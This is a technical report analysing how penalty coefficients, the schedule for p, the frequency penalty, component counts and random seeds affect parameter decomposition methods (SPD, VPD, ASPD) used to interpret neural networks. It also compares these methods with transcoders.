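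Many small interferences can add up. If 100 inactive circuits each add or subtract 0.01 at random, together they usually change the output by about 0.1. Removing only the 50 or so that subtract shifts it by about 0.5 (own calculation). Bushnaq and colleagues use the general form of this argument against demanding complete robustness in VPD, because an adversary that could choose masks separately for each input could make every inactive circuit look important. When they evaluate VPD, they therefore make the adversary use the same masks for all inputs in a batch.

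The adversary also changes the effect of a given coefficient. It does the most damage to a single needed subcomponent by setting the mask equal to the subcomponent's importance g, which causes an error of d(1 − g)², three times the average under random masking. VPD gives its random and adversarial losses a weight of 0.5 each, so an ideal adversary would double the reconstruction term of SPD's formula. The same b would then be half as strong relative to that term (own calculation).

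Batch noise also limits how small β₃ can be. In the 100-function network, a batch of 2,048 inputs contains each feature about 20 times. If β₃ is tiny, the penalty's steady effect is too small to stand out from the random errors that come from so few examples. This is less of a problem for frequently active mechanisms, because they appear in hundreds of inputs per batch.

### Choosing p

SPD's penalty settings for its toy models look very different, probably in part because of the error measure. If the squared error averages over all the outputs, losing one feature raises the error less in a network with more outputs, so the penalty has to be smaller to match. The last column of the table corrects for this (own calculation).

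| Network | β₃ | p | β₃ × number of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, with or without identity | 0.003 | 1 | 0.015 |
| 40 features, with or without identity | 0.0001 | 2 | 0.004 |
| 100 functions, one layer | 0.00001 | 2 | 0.001 |
| 100 functions, two layers | 0.00001 | 2 | 0.001 |
| 102 functions, three layers | 0.000005 | 2 | 0.0005 |

The correction reduces the spread from a factor of 600 to about 30, or to 8 among the networks with p = 2. Bushnaq and colleagues expected many values of p to give similar results on the toy models of superposition.

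A drawback of p = 2 is that the penalty is almost flat near 0, so a subcomponent with a tiny effect keeps a tiny importance. This may explain why many importances in the three-layer network were slightly above 0 without mattering much. A small p penalises such values far more, so the sum is closer to a count of the subcomponents in use. For example, an importance of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the sum at p = 2 but 0.40 at p = 0.4 (own calculation).

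Starting with a small p is risky, however, because for any p below 1 the penalty rises infinitely steeply from 0. A subcomponent with an importance of exactly 0 therefore tends to stay there, even if the network depends on it. At p = 2, any effect on the output is enough to raise the importance again (own calculation). Bushnaq and colleagues found training much easier at larger values such as 2, so VPD starts at 2.0 and lowers p linearly to 0.4 over the whole run. In the language model's 400,000-step run, p reaches 1 at step 250,000 (own calculation).

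As a result, the final importances seem fairly clear-cut. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept every subcomponent with an importance above 0 at full strength and removed the rest, the language model's prediction loss was 2.94. Raising the cutoff to 0.1 increased the loss only to 2.95, and a cutoff of 0.5 gave 3.02. The subcomponents with importances between 0 and 0.1 therefore had very little combined effect on the loss.

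Lowering p during training also makes the penalty harsher, even though the coefficient stays at 0.0002. The number of subcomponents in use starts high and keeps falling, so a count taken halfway through a run is a poor guide to the final count. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend watching the value of the penalty early in training, because it is a better predictor. They also advise tuning the coefficient rather than the schedule for p.

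VPD's coefficient gives a rough idea of whether training would keep an inserted 768-dimensional identity. Removing the identity would leave the model guessing at random among 50,277 tokens and raise its prediction loss by about 8. Split equally among the 768 pieces, that is 0.011 each, or about 50 times the coefficient. At p = 0.4, the formula would drop only pieces with less than about a twentieth of an equal share (own calculation). The importance penalty alone should therefore leave most of the identity in place if the signal is spread fairly evenly, but VPD's frequency penalty would add to the total penalty on every piece.

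### Telling whether the coefficient is right

On a real network, nobody can look up d for each mechanism. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest some rules of thumb in addition to checking that known mechanisms are recovered. The masked network should perform almost as well as the original, and its reconstruction losses shouldn't exceed what interference between mechanisms could plausibly cause. Running all the subcomponents unmasked should restore the original performance. At least some importances should be 1 on most inputs; if not, β₃ is probably too high.

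The last check can mislead when a network has a rank-one mechanism that has a large effect and is needed on every input. Its importance could stay near 1 while the penalty shrinks the other importances, so it's safer to run the check separately for each matrix and leave out the most frequently active subcomponents.

The first check can be met to varying degrees. With random masks, VPD's prediction loss was 2.84, compared with 2.71 for the original model. Bushnaq and colleagues calculate that the original model had reached 2.84 after 27 percent of its training compute. The increase in loss is hard to call negligible, although a lower coefficient would presumably have left more subcomponents in use.

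VPD still requires tuning. Its developers describe the importance coefficient as "typically one of the most sensitive hyperparameters" and list it with the learning rates for the decomposition and the adversary as the settings that usually take the most work. They keep the weights of the two reconstruction losses fixed so that the coefficient is always set against the same scale. They also suggest lowering the coefficient when the frequency penalty is raised, since both penalties push towards fewer active subcomponents.

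A later method, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), avoids the coefficient by returning to a fixed budget. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) introduced ASPD, which ties each weight component to a feature of the activations. Its BatchTopK rule keeps only the largest feature activations in a batch, up to a chosen average per token. Each component is either fully on or fully off, so importances can't shrink. Cao and colleagues set the average to 32 components in their experiments on single matrices from three language models.

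This brings back the problem that made APD so sensitive to k. A block of rank 50 that every token needs can't fit into a budget of 32. ASPD also omits VPD's losses for faithful weights and robust ablation, which had mixed or negative effects in Cao and colleagues' tests. Without those losses, nothing prevents ASPD from splitting such a block into specialised pieces, as a transcoder can. For mechanisms that every token needs, a badly chosen coefficient seems easier to detect than a badly chosen budget, because a coefficient lets the number of active subcomponents rise.

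The table combines the advice in the SPD and VPD papers with the calculations above.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Several subcomponents are important for one feature, or the number in use is close to the matrix's rank | Coefficient too low | Raise it, and compare runs only once p has reached its final value |
| Few importances are near 1 and reconstruction is poor | Coefficient too high | Lower it |
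| An always-needed block breaks into about one piece per feature | Masks below zero, possibly with too high a coefficient | Clip masks at 0 first, then lower the coefficient |
| A planted identity loses some of its pieces | Each piece has too small an effect per use | Remove those directions from the original model; if its predictions get worse, lower the coefficient |
| Many importances are slightly above 0 but have little effect | p too high at the end of training, or interference | Lower p gradually, or count only importances above 0.1 |
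| Needed subcomponents stay at 0 from early in training | p below 1 too soon, or several weakened pieces in series | Start at p = 2 and include runs that mask only one matrix |

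## Adding a penalty on how often a component is used: VPD

The importance penalty treats rare and frequent mechanisms alike, but it does not correct one kind of wrong decomposition. VPD addresses this with a second penalty that depends directly on how often a component is used.

### Two circuits in one subcomponent

Suppose a weight matrix contains two unrelated circuits, A and B. A reads the direction v_A, B reads v_B, and both write along u. Their rank-one pieces add up to

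u v_Aᵀ + u v_Bᵀ = u (v_A + v_B)ᵀ

which also has rank one, so a single subcomponent can hold both circuits. If an input uses only A and its activations have no component along v_B, the merged piece writes exactly what A would write alone. Two circuits that read the same direction and write along different ones can merge too, as long as something later in the network blocks the unwanted output.

The merged piece sums correctly, has the lowest possible rank and passes every ablation test. Its importance penalty is also no higher, because an input that uses one of the circuits needs one subcomponent either way, and an input that uses both needs one instead of two. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that the penalty therefore doesn't favor separating A from B, and slightly favors merging them if any input uses both.

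Lee Sharkey noticed signs of this in some VPD decompositions. Certain subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the activations pointed strongly along v and the other when they pointed strongly against it. Training can separate the two computations only if their activations also differ in some other direction. If the two groups of activations are exact opposites, any subcomponent that responds to one group also responds to the other (own calculation).

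### Sixty-four circuits in eight pieces

A hand-built network gives a cleaner example. *Ping pong computation in superposition* describes a design in which exactly one of many small circuits runs on each input. The design divides each layer into blocks of neurons, and the signal passes back and forth between two of them. The input determines which two, and a large negative bias turns off the rest. With eight choices for each block, there are 64 pairs, each of which can have its own circuit. Bushnaq and colleagues consider a version with 64 rank-one circuits in layers of width 21.

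This is easiest to picture with one neuron per block. The weights from one layer's blocks to the next then form an 8×8 matrix, and each of its 64 entries belongs to a different circuit. The eight entries in a column start from the same neuron and together form a rank-one matrix. If the signal starts in the third neuron, the third column sends it to all eight target neurons, and the bias silences the seven wrong ones. The column can therefore serve as one subcomponent for eight circuits, and the network needs it exactly when one of them is running.

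Each input uses one piece of this matrix whether it is decomposed into 64 entries, eight columns or eight rows, so the importance penalty is 1 in all three cases. But each column would be active for eight unrelated reasons. Bushnaq and colleagues present this as a theoretical example, not an experiment. It also bears on the earlier question of whether a matrix can have more pieces than dimensions. The right decomposition here has 64 pieces, though the matrix has rank at most eight, and the importance penalty alone wouldn't lead SPD to find them.

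### The formula and the cost of each use

To separate merged circuits, the total penalty on a subcomponent has to grow slightly faster than its frequency. A subcomponent that matters on half of all inputs should then cost more than two that each matter on a quarter. VPD's frequency penalty does this by multiplying each use by the logarithm of the number of uses. For a batch of N text positions, let

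s_c = Σ g_cᵖ

be the sum of subcomponent c's causal importances over the whole batch, each raised to the power p. If every importance is 0 or 1, s_c is the number of positions that use the subcomponent. The penalty is

L_frequency = (1/N) Σ_c s_c log₂(1 + s_c)

The importance penalty is the same expression without the logarithm. Bushnaq and colleagues give it a coefficient of 0.0002 and the frequency penalty half as much, 0.0001. Measured in units of the importance coefficient, each use of a subcomponent then costs

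1 + ½ log₂(1 + s_c)

Their batches contain 64 sequences of 512 tokens, or 32,768 positions. This gives the following costs (own calculation):

| Share of positions that use the subcomponent | Uses per batch | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 32,768 | 8.5 |
| 50% | 16,384 | 8.0 |
| 10% | 3,277 | 6.8 |
| 1% | 328 | 5.2 |
| 0.1% | 33 | 3.5 |
| One use per batch | 1 | 1.5 |

Without the frequency penalty, every entry in the last column would be 1.

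Splitting a subcomponent into two that share its uses equally lowers the penalty per use by about 0.5. If the 64 circuits are equally common, each column is used on an eighth of the inputs and has a penalty of 7.0 per use, compared with 5.5 for each single entry (own calculation). The correct decomposition, into single entries, therefore has a 21 percent lower penalty, whereas it had no advantage before the penalty on frequency was added.

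The logarithm keeps the effect mild. The penalty per use is 5.7 times as large for a constantly used subcomponent as for one that the network uses once per batch. If the penalty per use grew in proportion to s_c instead, the ratio would be 32,768.

The frequency penalty is still a large part of what VPD minimises. Bushnaq and colleagues record an importance loss of 1,102 at the end of the language model's training run, before multiplying by the coefficient. The model uses 205 subcomponents per position and each adds at most about 1 to the importance penalty, so that penalty alone can't exceed about 205. The 1,102 only makes sense as the sum of both penalties, which their code calculates together. On that reading, the frequency penalty supplies about four-fifths of the total despite its smaller coefficient, and each use of a subcomponent adds at least 5.4 to it on average (own calculation).

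### Why frequent parts might need more precision

Bushnaq and colleagues derive the logarithm from description length, as Braun and colleagues did for APD's losses. They reason that any description of a subcomponent has to round its numbers, and that rounding does more damage when the network uses the subcomponent more often.

1. Suppose the description stores each number with b bits. Each extra bit halves the rounding error, so its size is δ ≈ a₁ 2⁻ᵇ for some constant a₁.
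2. On every input where the subcomponent matters, the error changes the output and raises the KL divergence by some amount h(δ). On other inputs it has no effect.
3. With s uses in a batch, the total damage is s·h(δ). It has to stay below a fixed limit ε.
4. For small errors, h(δ) is approximately a₂ δⁿ, where a₂ is a constant and n is a whole number.
5. Combining these gives b > (1/n) log₂ s + a constant.

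The description of each input includes every subcomponent that matters for it, so over a batch a subcomponent takes up s·b bits per stored number. This total includes a term proportional to s log₂ s. The constant part of b adds the same amount for every use, so it belongs with the importance penalty.

The paper leaves n open, but n = 2 is the natural value when the decomposition starts out matching the model exactly, because the KL divergence is then at its minimum of zero and small errors raise it quadratically. With n = 2, the rounding error of a subcomponent in constant use would have to be 181 times smaller than that of one used once per batch, which would take 7.5 more bits per number (own calculation). A cost of ½ log₂ s per use happens to have the same shape as VPD's published setting.

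The derivation depends on several assumptions:

- The importances are exactly 0 or 1.
- An error in an unimportant subcomponent doesn't change the output at all.
- An error of a given size does the same damage in every subcomponent and on every input where that subcomponent matters.
- The errors are small enough for the approximation in step 4.
- Each subcomponent has its own error limit, so the errors of different subcomponents don't add up or cancel.

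The third assumption is doubtful for constant mechanisms. A constant mechanism with a weak effect could tolerate much coarser rounding than a rare one with a strong effect, but the formula gives more bits to the constant one.

A bigger issue is that the derivation counts the subcomponent's weights again on every input. That suits a reader who looks at each input in isolation, but a reader who goes through many inputs could learn the weights once and afterwards only need to know which subcomponents were active. Frequent subcomponents would then take fewer bits per use. A piece of a 768×3,072 matrix contains 3,840 numbers, so 7.5 extra bits for each come to 28,800 bits, or 0.9 bits per use if the piece is always active. But an efficient code gives frequent items shorter labels, which saves up to 15 bits per use compared with an item that appears once per batch (own calculation). Whether an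 always-needed mechanism should be penalized more or less per use than a rare one therefore depends on whether the reader has to relearn it each time, and for something like an identity matrix, learning it once seems enough.

Bushnaq and colleagues say that the form of the penalty was "largely motivated by empirical iteration" and that the theory gives it some additional support. They want short descriptions of a network's computations, and they say that a short description of the weights in use is only a proxy for this. In the web version of the paper, they write that the penalty worked well enough in practice but that they aren't confident it is the best choice.

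### What changes for an always-needed mechanism

The frequency penalty makes the trade-off between penalty and error depend on how often a subcomponent is used. With the importance penalty alone, frequency cancelled out. By the single-subcomponent formula for p = 0.4, a subcomponent is kept only if removing it raises the error by at least 1/0.35 times the penalty on a use. The table applies this condition at VPD's settings (own calculation).

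| Subcomponent | Smallest effect per use that survives, in KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Any frequency, importance penalty only | 0.0006 |
| One use per batch | 0.0009 |
| Used at 1% of positions | 0.0030 |
| Used at every position | 0.0049 |

An ideal adversary would halve all four numbers but leave the ratios between them the same.

The first row exaggerates the change, because the developers tuned the importance coefficient with the frequency penalty on and would presumably have used a higher coefficient without it. A uniform penalty of the same total size, 5.4 per use, is a fairer comparison. VPD's penalty is about 1.6 times as large as this uniform one for a subcomponent that is always needed, and less than a third as large for one used once per batch (own calculation). The mechanisms most at risk are constant and weak, such as a small correction that the network applies at every position.

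The frequency penalty could also damage a strong mechanism if its rank is high. For an inserted 768-dimensional identity, the penalty raises the signal each piece needs to survive from about a twentieth of an equal share to nearly half of one, or to nearly a quarter if the adversary is ideal (own calculation). Signals in a real network are rarely spread evenly, so the decomposition could lose many of the weaker directions. The whole identity would add about 1.3 to the loss at each position, compared with 0.22 for everything in the model now.

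As with the importance penalty, splitting an always-needed mechanism into weaker copies or rearranging the pieces of its block doesn't avoid the frequency penalty. A split lowers this penalty only when the network needs the new pieces on different inputs.

That condition also limits how well the penalty corrects the fault it was designed for. If circuits A and B, which share an output direction, run independently of each other, separating them lowers the penalty on each use, but an input that needs both then incurs a penalty for two subcomponents instead of one. At VPD's settings, separation gives the lower total loss only if each circuit runs at fewer than about 12 percent of positions (own calculation). Above that, keeping both in one subcomponent gives the lower loss, so the penalty raises the loss for frequently active mechanisms without preventing this kind of merging.

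The frequency penalty is more helpful when the circuits have different inputs and different outputs, so that their sum has rank two. Suppose each circuit runs at 90 percent of positions, independently of the other. Two pieces that each blend both circuits are then needed at 99 percent of positions. The importance penalty alone is already lower for pieces that each contain one circuit, at 1.80 per position compared with 1.98 for blended pieces. With both penalties, the totals are 15.2 and 16.8, so the advantage of separating the circuits is about nine times as large (own calculation). If both circuits run at every position, separating them still has no advantage.

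The frequency penalty also raises the risk of false splits. In the network with 100 functions and 50 neurons, adding it at the same relative weight, with batches of 2,048 inputs, raises the total penalty on the output block from 31.7 to about 196 per input. The total for an inexact split into one piece per function rises only from 1.0 to 3.2. Even if the researcher scales both penalties down until the total for the single-function pieces is 1.0 again, the false split's advantage is nearly twice what it was (own calculation). The ablation tests still count against that split, but they have to outweigh a larger reduction in the penalty.

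### The batch size changes the penalty

The logarithm contains the number of uses in a batch, not the share of positions. A subcomponent used at 1 percent of positions therefore receives a larger penalty when the batch grows, even though the network has not changed. The penalties below assume that each batch contains the average number of uses (own calculation).

| Share of positions | 8 sequences | 64 sequences, as published | 512 sequences |
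|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.0 | 8.5 | 10.0 |
| 1% | 3.7 | 5.2 | 6.7 |
| 0.1% | 2.2 | 3.5 | 5.0 |

Each doubling of the batch size adds about 0.5 to the penalty per use, except for subcomponents that are very rarely used. Doubling the sequence length has the same effect, because the penalty counts uses at every position.

Batch size hardly changes the incentive to separate merged circuits, since halving a subcomponent's uses always lowers the penalty by about 0.5 per use. A larger batch mainly acts like a stronger importance penalty. This follows from how Bushnaq and colleagues derived the formula. They started from f log₂ f, where f is the share of positions at which the subcomponent is used, and this doesn't depend on batch size. They then replaced the share with the count, noting that the importance penalty can absorb the difference.

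To keep the penalties the same, the researcher has to lower the importance coefficient by the frequency coefficient each time the batch doubles. Starting from the published values, the importance coefficient would be 0.0001 at 128 sequences, zero at 256 and negative for larger batches (own calculation). A simpler solution is to multiply the count by 32,768/N before taking the logarithm, which keeps the published penalties at any batch size. Anyone training on several processors would also need to add up the counts from all of them first, or the penalty would reflect only the part of the batch that each processor handles.

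### Tuning the coefficient

Bushnaq and colleagues recommend starting with a frequency coefficient of about half the importance coefficient and changing it only if problems appear. If the frequency coefficient is too low, the decomposition tends to have fewer subcomponents, and too many of them mix unrelated roles. The coefficient needs some tuning, but they don't include it among the three settings that usually need the most tuning.

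In the VPD paper's own run, a weight of one half made the frequency penalty about four times as large as the importance penalty. The recommended ratio also comes from batches of 64 sequences, or 32,768 positions. With 512 sequences per batch, the same ratio would give a constantly active subcomponent a penalty of 10.0 per use.

The VPD paper describes what happens when the coefficient is too low, but for a coefficient that is too high it mentions only the general pressure towards fewer active subcomponents. The arithmetic of the penalty suggests a more specific sign, which is that weak subcomponents that are often active should lose their importance before equally weak ones that are rarely active. A researcher could check this by comparing the most frequently active subcomponents between runs. Counting the active subcomponents per position wouldn't be enough, because a drop in that number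 looks like an improvement.

Small leftover importances can also distort the penalty. At p = 0.4, an importance of 0.001 counts as 0.063 of a use. If a subcomponent has a real role at only 0.1 percent of positions but an importance of 0.001 everywhere else, the formula counts about 2,100 uses instead of 33, and the penalty per real use is 6.5 instead of 3.5 (own calculation). This usefully pushes the leftover importances towards exactly zero, but until they reach it, the subcomponent receives the same penalty as one used far more often.

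### No published test isolates the penalty

None of the control runs that Bushnaq and colleagues list for their language model removes the frequency penalty or changes its strength. The runs remove the adversarial loss, change the number of subcomponents, repeat the decomposition with other random seeds or add a loss on the hidden activations. Bushnaq and colleagues thank Param Luhadiya for exploratory work on the penalty, so some unpublished results probably exist. Comparing VPD with SPD doesn't isolate the penalty's effect, because VPD also changed the masks, the predictors and the schedule for p.

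The penalty doesn't remove every constant mechanism. In the finished decomposition, the two attention subcomponents mentioned earlier remain important at nearly every position, despite a penalty of about 8.5 per use. But these presumably have a large effect on the output, and the prediction concerns mechanisms with a small one. We can't tell from the subcomponents that remain which weaker mechanisms the penalty removed.

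An outside comparison by Cao and colleagues, who applied VPD to single matrices in three larger language models, doesn't settle the matter either. In Gemma-2-2B, a language model judge asked to spot an example that didn't belong to a VPD component scored 0.20, the rate for guessing. The average overlap between the tokens on which two components were active was 0.44, compared with 0.03 for their own method. That is a poor result for VPD, since the frequency penalty should favour components with separate uses. However, they did not vary the penalty, and they excluded extremely frequent components before measuring the overlap. VPD also improved when they added a loss on the output of the matrix itself, which suggests that a weak training signal caused at least part of the problem.

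The formula therefore predicts harm to always-needed mechanisms, but nobody has published a measurement of it. Two small networks whose correct decompositions are known could be used to test this directly. The test would check whether the penalty separates the 64 circuits in the ping pong network, and whether all ten pieces of the identity survive in the model with 40 features and a hidden identity. For the language model, the right control would be a run without the frequency penalty and with an importance coefficient of about 0.0011, which would keep the total penalty roughly the same (own calculation). If the prediction is correct, that run should retain more of the weak subcomponents that the model uses at nearly every position.

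## Choosing the number of components and checking that the result is stable

SPD and VPD can keep or discard the subcomponents they start with but can't add new ones, so the researcher has to choose a starting number, C, for each matrix. If C is too low, some mechanisms won't get their own subcomponent. If it's too high, the extra subcomponents should become inactive during training and only use extra memory and computing time. But they may instead stay active and needlessly split mechanisms that were already complete.

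### Why C can be larger than the rank

A matrix in superposition can contain more mechanisms than its rank. In the small toy model, W has rank 2 but contains five mechanisms. The gap is larger in the two-layer and three-layer networks that compute about 100 functions, because each layer has only some of the neurons. The table shows how many subcomponents Bushnaq and colleagues gave each matrix in the SPD paper and how many SPD used. The last column divides the total rank of the output block by the number of layers (own calculation).

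| Network | C per matrix | Highest possible rank | Used in each input matrix | Used in each output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Two layers | 400 | 25 | 100 | 25 |
| Three layers | 500 | 17 | 102 | 17 |

In the three-layer network, SPD used six times as many components in each input matrix as the rank requires. In the output matrices, which the network seems to use as one block, SPD used only as many components as the rank requires, even though 29 times that many were available.

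The right C also depends on the data. Vigouroux and Sharkey varied C for the one-layer network and found that a full decomposition needs at least 100 subcomponents per matrix. When they looked only for the mechanisms behind three of the functions, five were enough.

The number of subcomponents, C, must be at least the rank of any block that is always needed. If a researcher planted a 768-dimensional identity in a language model and gave it 512 subcomponents, their sum would miss at least a third of the signal at every position, assuming the signal is spread evenly across the dimensions (own calculation).

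### What happens to the surplus

In the small toy model with a hidden identity, 15 of W's 20 subcomponents and 18 of the identity's 20 shrank to almost nothing. Splitting a needed subcomponent with a surplus one would raise the penalty, because the network would then need both halves. If the surplus subcomponent has an importance of 0, random masking turns any effect it has on the output into an error, which training can remove by moving the useful weights into a subcomponent with high importance.

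A dead subcomponent can still contain weights, however, as long as they don't affect the output. Faithfulness requires the subcomponents to add up to the whole matrix, including directions absent from the data, so some subcomponents must hold the weights for those directions. In the toy models of superposition, the data cover every direction, so the dead subcomponents end up nearly empty, but they may not in a language model.

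The query matrix in the second layer of VPD's language model is a likely example. It has 768 rows and columns but only 15 alive subcomponents, so their sum has rank at most 15. Unless training left this matrix with an unusually low rank, most of its directions must be in the 497 dead subcomponents or in the Δ-component (own calculation). The Δ-component is the difference between the original matrix and the sum of its subcomponents. VPD always gives it an importance of 0, so it has to be removable on every input, and a separate loss keeps it small.

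### The counts in the language model

Bushnaq and colleagues started VPD with 38,912 subcomponents across the language model's 24 matrices, and 9,972 were alive at the end. The four layers each started with the same number of subcomponents but ended with very different numbers alive. The third column of numbers was calculated for this report.

| Layer | C | Alive | C divided by alive | In use per position |
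|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9,728 | 3,709 | 2.6 | 44.6 |
| Second | 9,728 | 848 | 11.5 | 18.9 |
| Third | 9,728 | 1,943 | 5.0 | 49.5 |
| Fourth | 9,728 | 3,472 | 2.8 | 92.0 |
| Total | 38,912 | 9,972 | 3.9 | 205.0 |

Within each layer, the number of components, C, depended on the type of matrix. C was several times the maximum possible rank for the neuron layer's two matrices, but below it for the query and key matrices.

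| Matrix | Highest possible rank | C | Alive in the second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron layer, input | 768 | 3,072 | 462 together with the output matrix |
| Neuron layer, output | 768 | 3,584 | (included above) |
| Attention, query | 768 | 512 | 15 |
| Attention, key | 768 | 512 | 48 |
| Attention, value | 768 | 1,024 | 226 |
| Attention, output | 768 | 1,024 | 97 |

The figure of 462 is the layer's total minus its four attention matrices (own calculation).

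If the model had used a query matrix as one always-needed block of full rank, 512 subcomponents couldn't have represented it. VPD would have had to leave part of the matrix in the Δ-component, and the masked runs would have shown large errors. The second layer's query matrix had 15 alive subcomponents, so the limit was evidently not a problem there.

The surplus subcomponents take extra memory. All the subcomponents together contain about 121 million numbers, compared with 28 million weights in the matrices they describe, and their memory use grows in proportion to C (own calculation).

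### Finding the cutoff between alive and dead

Nobody knows the right number of subcomponents, C, for a new model in advance, so Bushnaq and colleagues recommend starting with too many in an exploratory run. After the run, the researcher averages each subcomponent's importance over a batch, sorts the averages and plots them on a logarithmic scale. The curve usually drops sharply at some point, and the subcomponents before the drop are the ones in use.

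If importances are either 0 or 1, the average is the share of positions that use the subcomponent. A subcomponent needed at every position averages 1, far above the cutoff, so one batch is enough to recognise it. Rarely used subcomponents are harder to recognise. In a batch of 32,768 positions, a single use gives an average of 0.00003. A subcomponent used once per million positions would show up in only about 3 percent of batches (own calculation), so a researcher who looks at one batch would usually count it as dead. Averaging over a few hundred batches would avoid this.

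The average also doesn't distinguish frequency from strength. An importance of 0.001 at every position gives the same average as an importance of 1 at every thousandth position, although the former may be meaningless. Checking how often a subcomponent's importance exceeds 0.1 is therefore useful before deciding that it is alive. Bushnaq and colleagues still prefer the curve to counting the positions where a subcomponent has any importance, because many subcomponents have tiny, meaningless importances that distort the count.

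They report that training works best when C is larger than the true number of subcomponents, but by no more than about a factor of two. They also describe C as "not extremely sensitive". Their own run supports this, since its C was 3.9 times the number of alive subcomponents overall and 34 times the number alive in the second layer's query matrix.

Applying the factor of two to every matrix could even do harm. It would leave that query matrix with about 30 subcomponents and move most of the unused weights into the Δ-component. The loss that keeps the Δ-component small would push the 30 subcomponents towards the matrix's largest directions, which aren't necessarily the ones the model uses. This is an inference from the losses, and no one has reported it. A researcher who cuts C this far should check whether the Δ-component grows.

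### Testing whether more subcomponents means more splitting

Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether VPD splits features by repeating the decomposition of the language model with 0.5, 2 and 4 times the original number of subcomponents. They compared these runs and the original with per-layer transcoders, which each approximate a single neuron layer, and cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can each write to several layers. They trained each kind of transcoder at two sizes, with about 4,000 and 32,000 latents.

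The number of alive subcomponents in VPD stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 across four runs as C rose from 19,456 to 155,648. The average number in use per position and the reconstruction quality also stayed about the same. With the transcoders, the number of alive latents grew roughly in proportion to the number available, and nearly all of them were in use. Bushnaq and colleagues report seeing the same pattern in every model they decomposed with SPD or VPD, including a smaller language model trained on simple stories, but don't give counts for those models.

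The flat count is good evidence that VPD doesn't keep splitting mechanisms when it has spare subcomponents. Even the smallest run had nearly three times as many subcomponents as it used, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain the flat count. For the same reason, the runs don't show what happens when C is too small.

The capacity test gives the original run fewer alive subcomponents than the 9,972 found by the earlier measure. The test counts a subcomponent as alive if it activates at least once per million tokens. The earlier measure requires an average importance above one in a million, which already implies an importance above 0 at least that often, so the test's count should be at least as high (own calculation). Either "activates" means exceeding some larger importance, or the test counts only subcomponents in the neuron layers, which are the part that transcoders replace. The four runs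 can still be compared with each other if they all used the same rule, but the two totals for the original run aren't comparable.

### Measuring splits directly

A rising count could mean that a method is splitting features or that a larger dictionary is finding new ones, so Bushnaq and colleagues checked whether single objects in a small decomposition corresponded to several objects in a large one. For the transcoders, they compared the directions that the latents write to, and for VPD, they compared the u vectors in the neuron layers' output matrices. They counted two objects as a match if the cosine similarity of these directions was above 0.5, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

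In the per-layer transcoder with 4,000 latents, 57.0 percent of alive latents had more than one match in the transcoder with 32,000. In VPD's smallest run, only 2.7 percent of alive subcomponents had more than one match in its largest run. The results were similar for any threshold between 0.3 and 0.7.

This comparison makes VPD look better than it should. A subcomponent can lack a double match because VPD didn't split it, or because it has no match at all in the other run. Many VPD subcomponents probably have no match. When Bushnaq and colleagues compared runs that differed only in their random seed, the average similarity between a u vector and its best match was 0.48, which is below the threshold. A fairer measure would exclude objects with no match and count how many of the rest have more than one. The flat count of alive subcomponents doesn't have this problem, so it's stronger evidence.

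The theoretical argument against splitting also assumes that unneeded parts can be removed in any combination. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the trained decomposition only partly satisfies this assumption. The losses therefore do not guarantee the flat count, which makes it a useful result.

### Do frequent mechanisms behave like rare ones?

Bushnaq and colleagues report the capacity test only for all subcomponents combined, so it doesn't directly show whether frequent and rare ones respond differently to a larger C. The total count would hardly reveal such a difference. If VPD split an always-needed block of rank 50 into 100 specialised pieces, the number of alive subcomponents would rise by 50, which is less than 1 percent of the total and much smaller than the spread between 6,500 and 7,000.

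The number of components in use per position is much more informative. Replacing that block with pieces that the model rarely needs would lower the average from 205 to a little over 155, which could hardly be called "approximately constant". But the same change to a block of rank 2 would lower the average by only about 1 percent (own calculation). VPD therefore probably did not split large constant blocks as C increased, but it could have split small ones without this test detecting it.

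The toy models give more direct evidence about frequent mechanisms. SPD kept the identity and the output blocks at their rank despite the surplus components. However, these blocks are simple, and only the identity's correct decomposition was known in advance.

A better test for the language model would group each run's subcomponents by how often the model needs them (at more than 90 percent of positions, at 10 to 90 percent, and so on) and compare the counts across all four runs. For a block that is always needed, the count above 90 percent should equal the block's rank in every run. If that count fell as C grew while the number of rare subcomponents increased, that would suggest splitting.

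### Repeating a decomposition with different random seeds

Training starts from random values, so another way to test a decomposition is to rerun training with a different seed. Bushnaq and colleagues found that SPD's results were robust to the seed on the toy model of superposition without a hidden identity, but reported that the two-layer and three-layer networks were sensitive to it, possibly because some starting values are unfavourable. A large surplus of subcomponents evidently doesn't solve this, since those networks had 400 and 500 per matrix.

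Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD on the language model with five seeds, keeping the other settings the same. They then paired each subcomponent in one run with the most similar subcomponent in another and averaged the similarities. They did the same for transcoders and for untrained VPD subcomponents.

| Method | What they compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| VPD | u vectors | 0.48 |
| VPD | v vectors | 0.52 |
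| VPD | whole rank-one pieces | 0.28 |
| VPD | groups of subcomponents | 0.32 |
| VPD before training | u or v vectors | 0.13 |
| VPD before training | whole rank-one pieces | 0.01 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on the model's output | latents | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on the model's output | latents | 0.35 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on each layer's output | latents | 0.81 |
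| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on each layer's output | latents | 0.61 |

VPD's scores are far above chance but far from 1. Whole pieces score lower than their u and v vectors do separately because the similarity of two rank-one pieces is their u similarity times their v similarity, and 0.48 × 0.52 is about 0.25.

Transcoders trained in the usual way are much more stable than VPD. They have to reproduce a layer's entire output, including activity that doesn't affect the model's predictions, so they have less freedom. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained them only on the model's final output, as they do with VPD, the advantage disappeared. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the training signal rather than from the choice to split weights or activations. Bushnaq and colleagues also trained a version of VPD with an extra loss on the hidden activations, which reduced the error on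 those activations from 0.41 to 0.33, but they don't report whether this made the subcomponents more stable.

Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much these scores matter. They suspect that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions instead of a single correct one, and they care more about faithfulness than about agreement between seeds. That's a reasonable priority, but it weakens any claim to have found the network's own parts. If a subcomponent appears with only one seed, an explanation of it may still be a valid account of what the weights do, but other accounts may be just as good.

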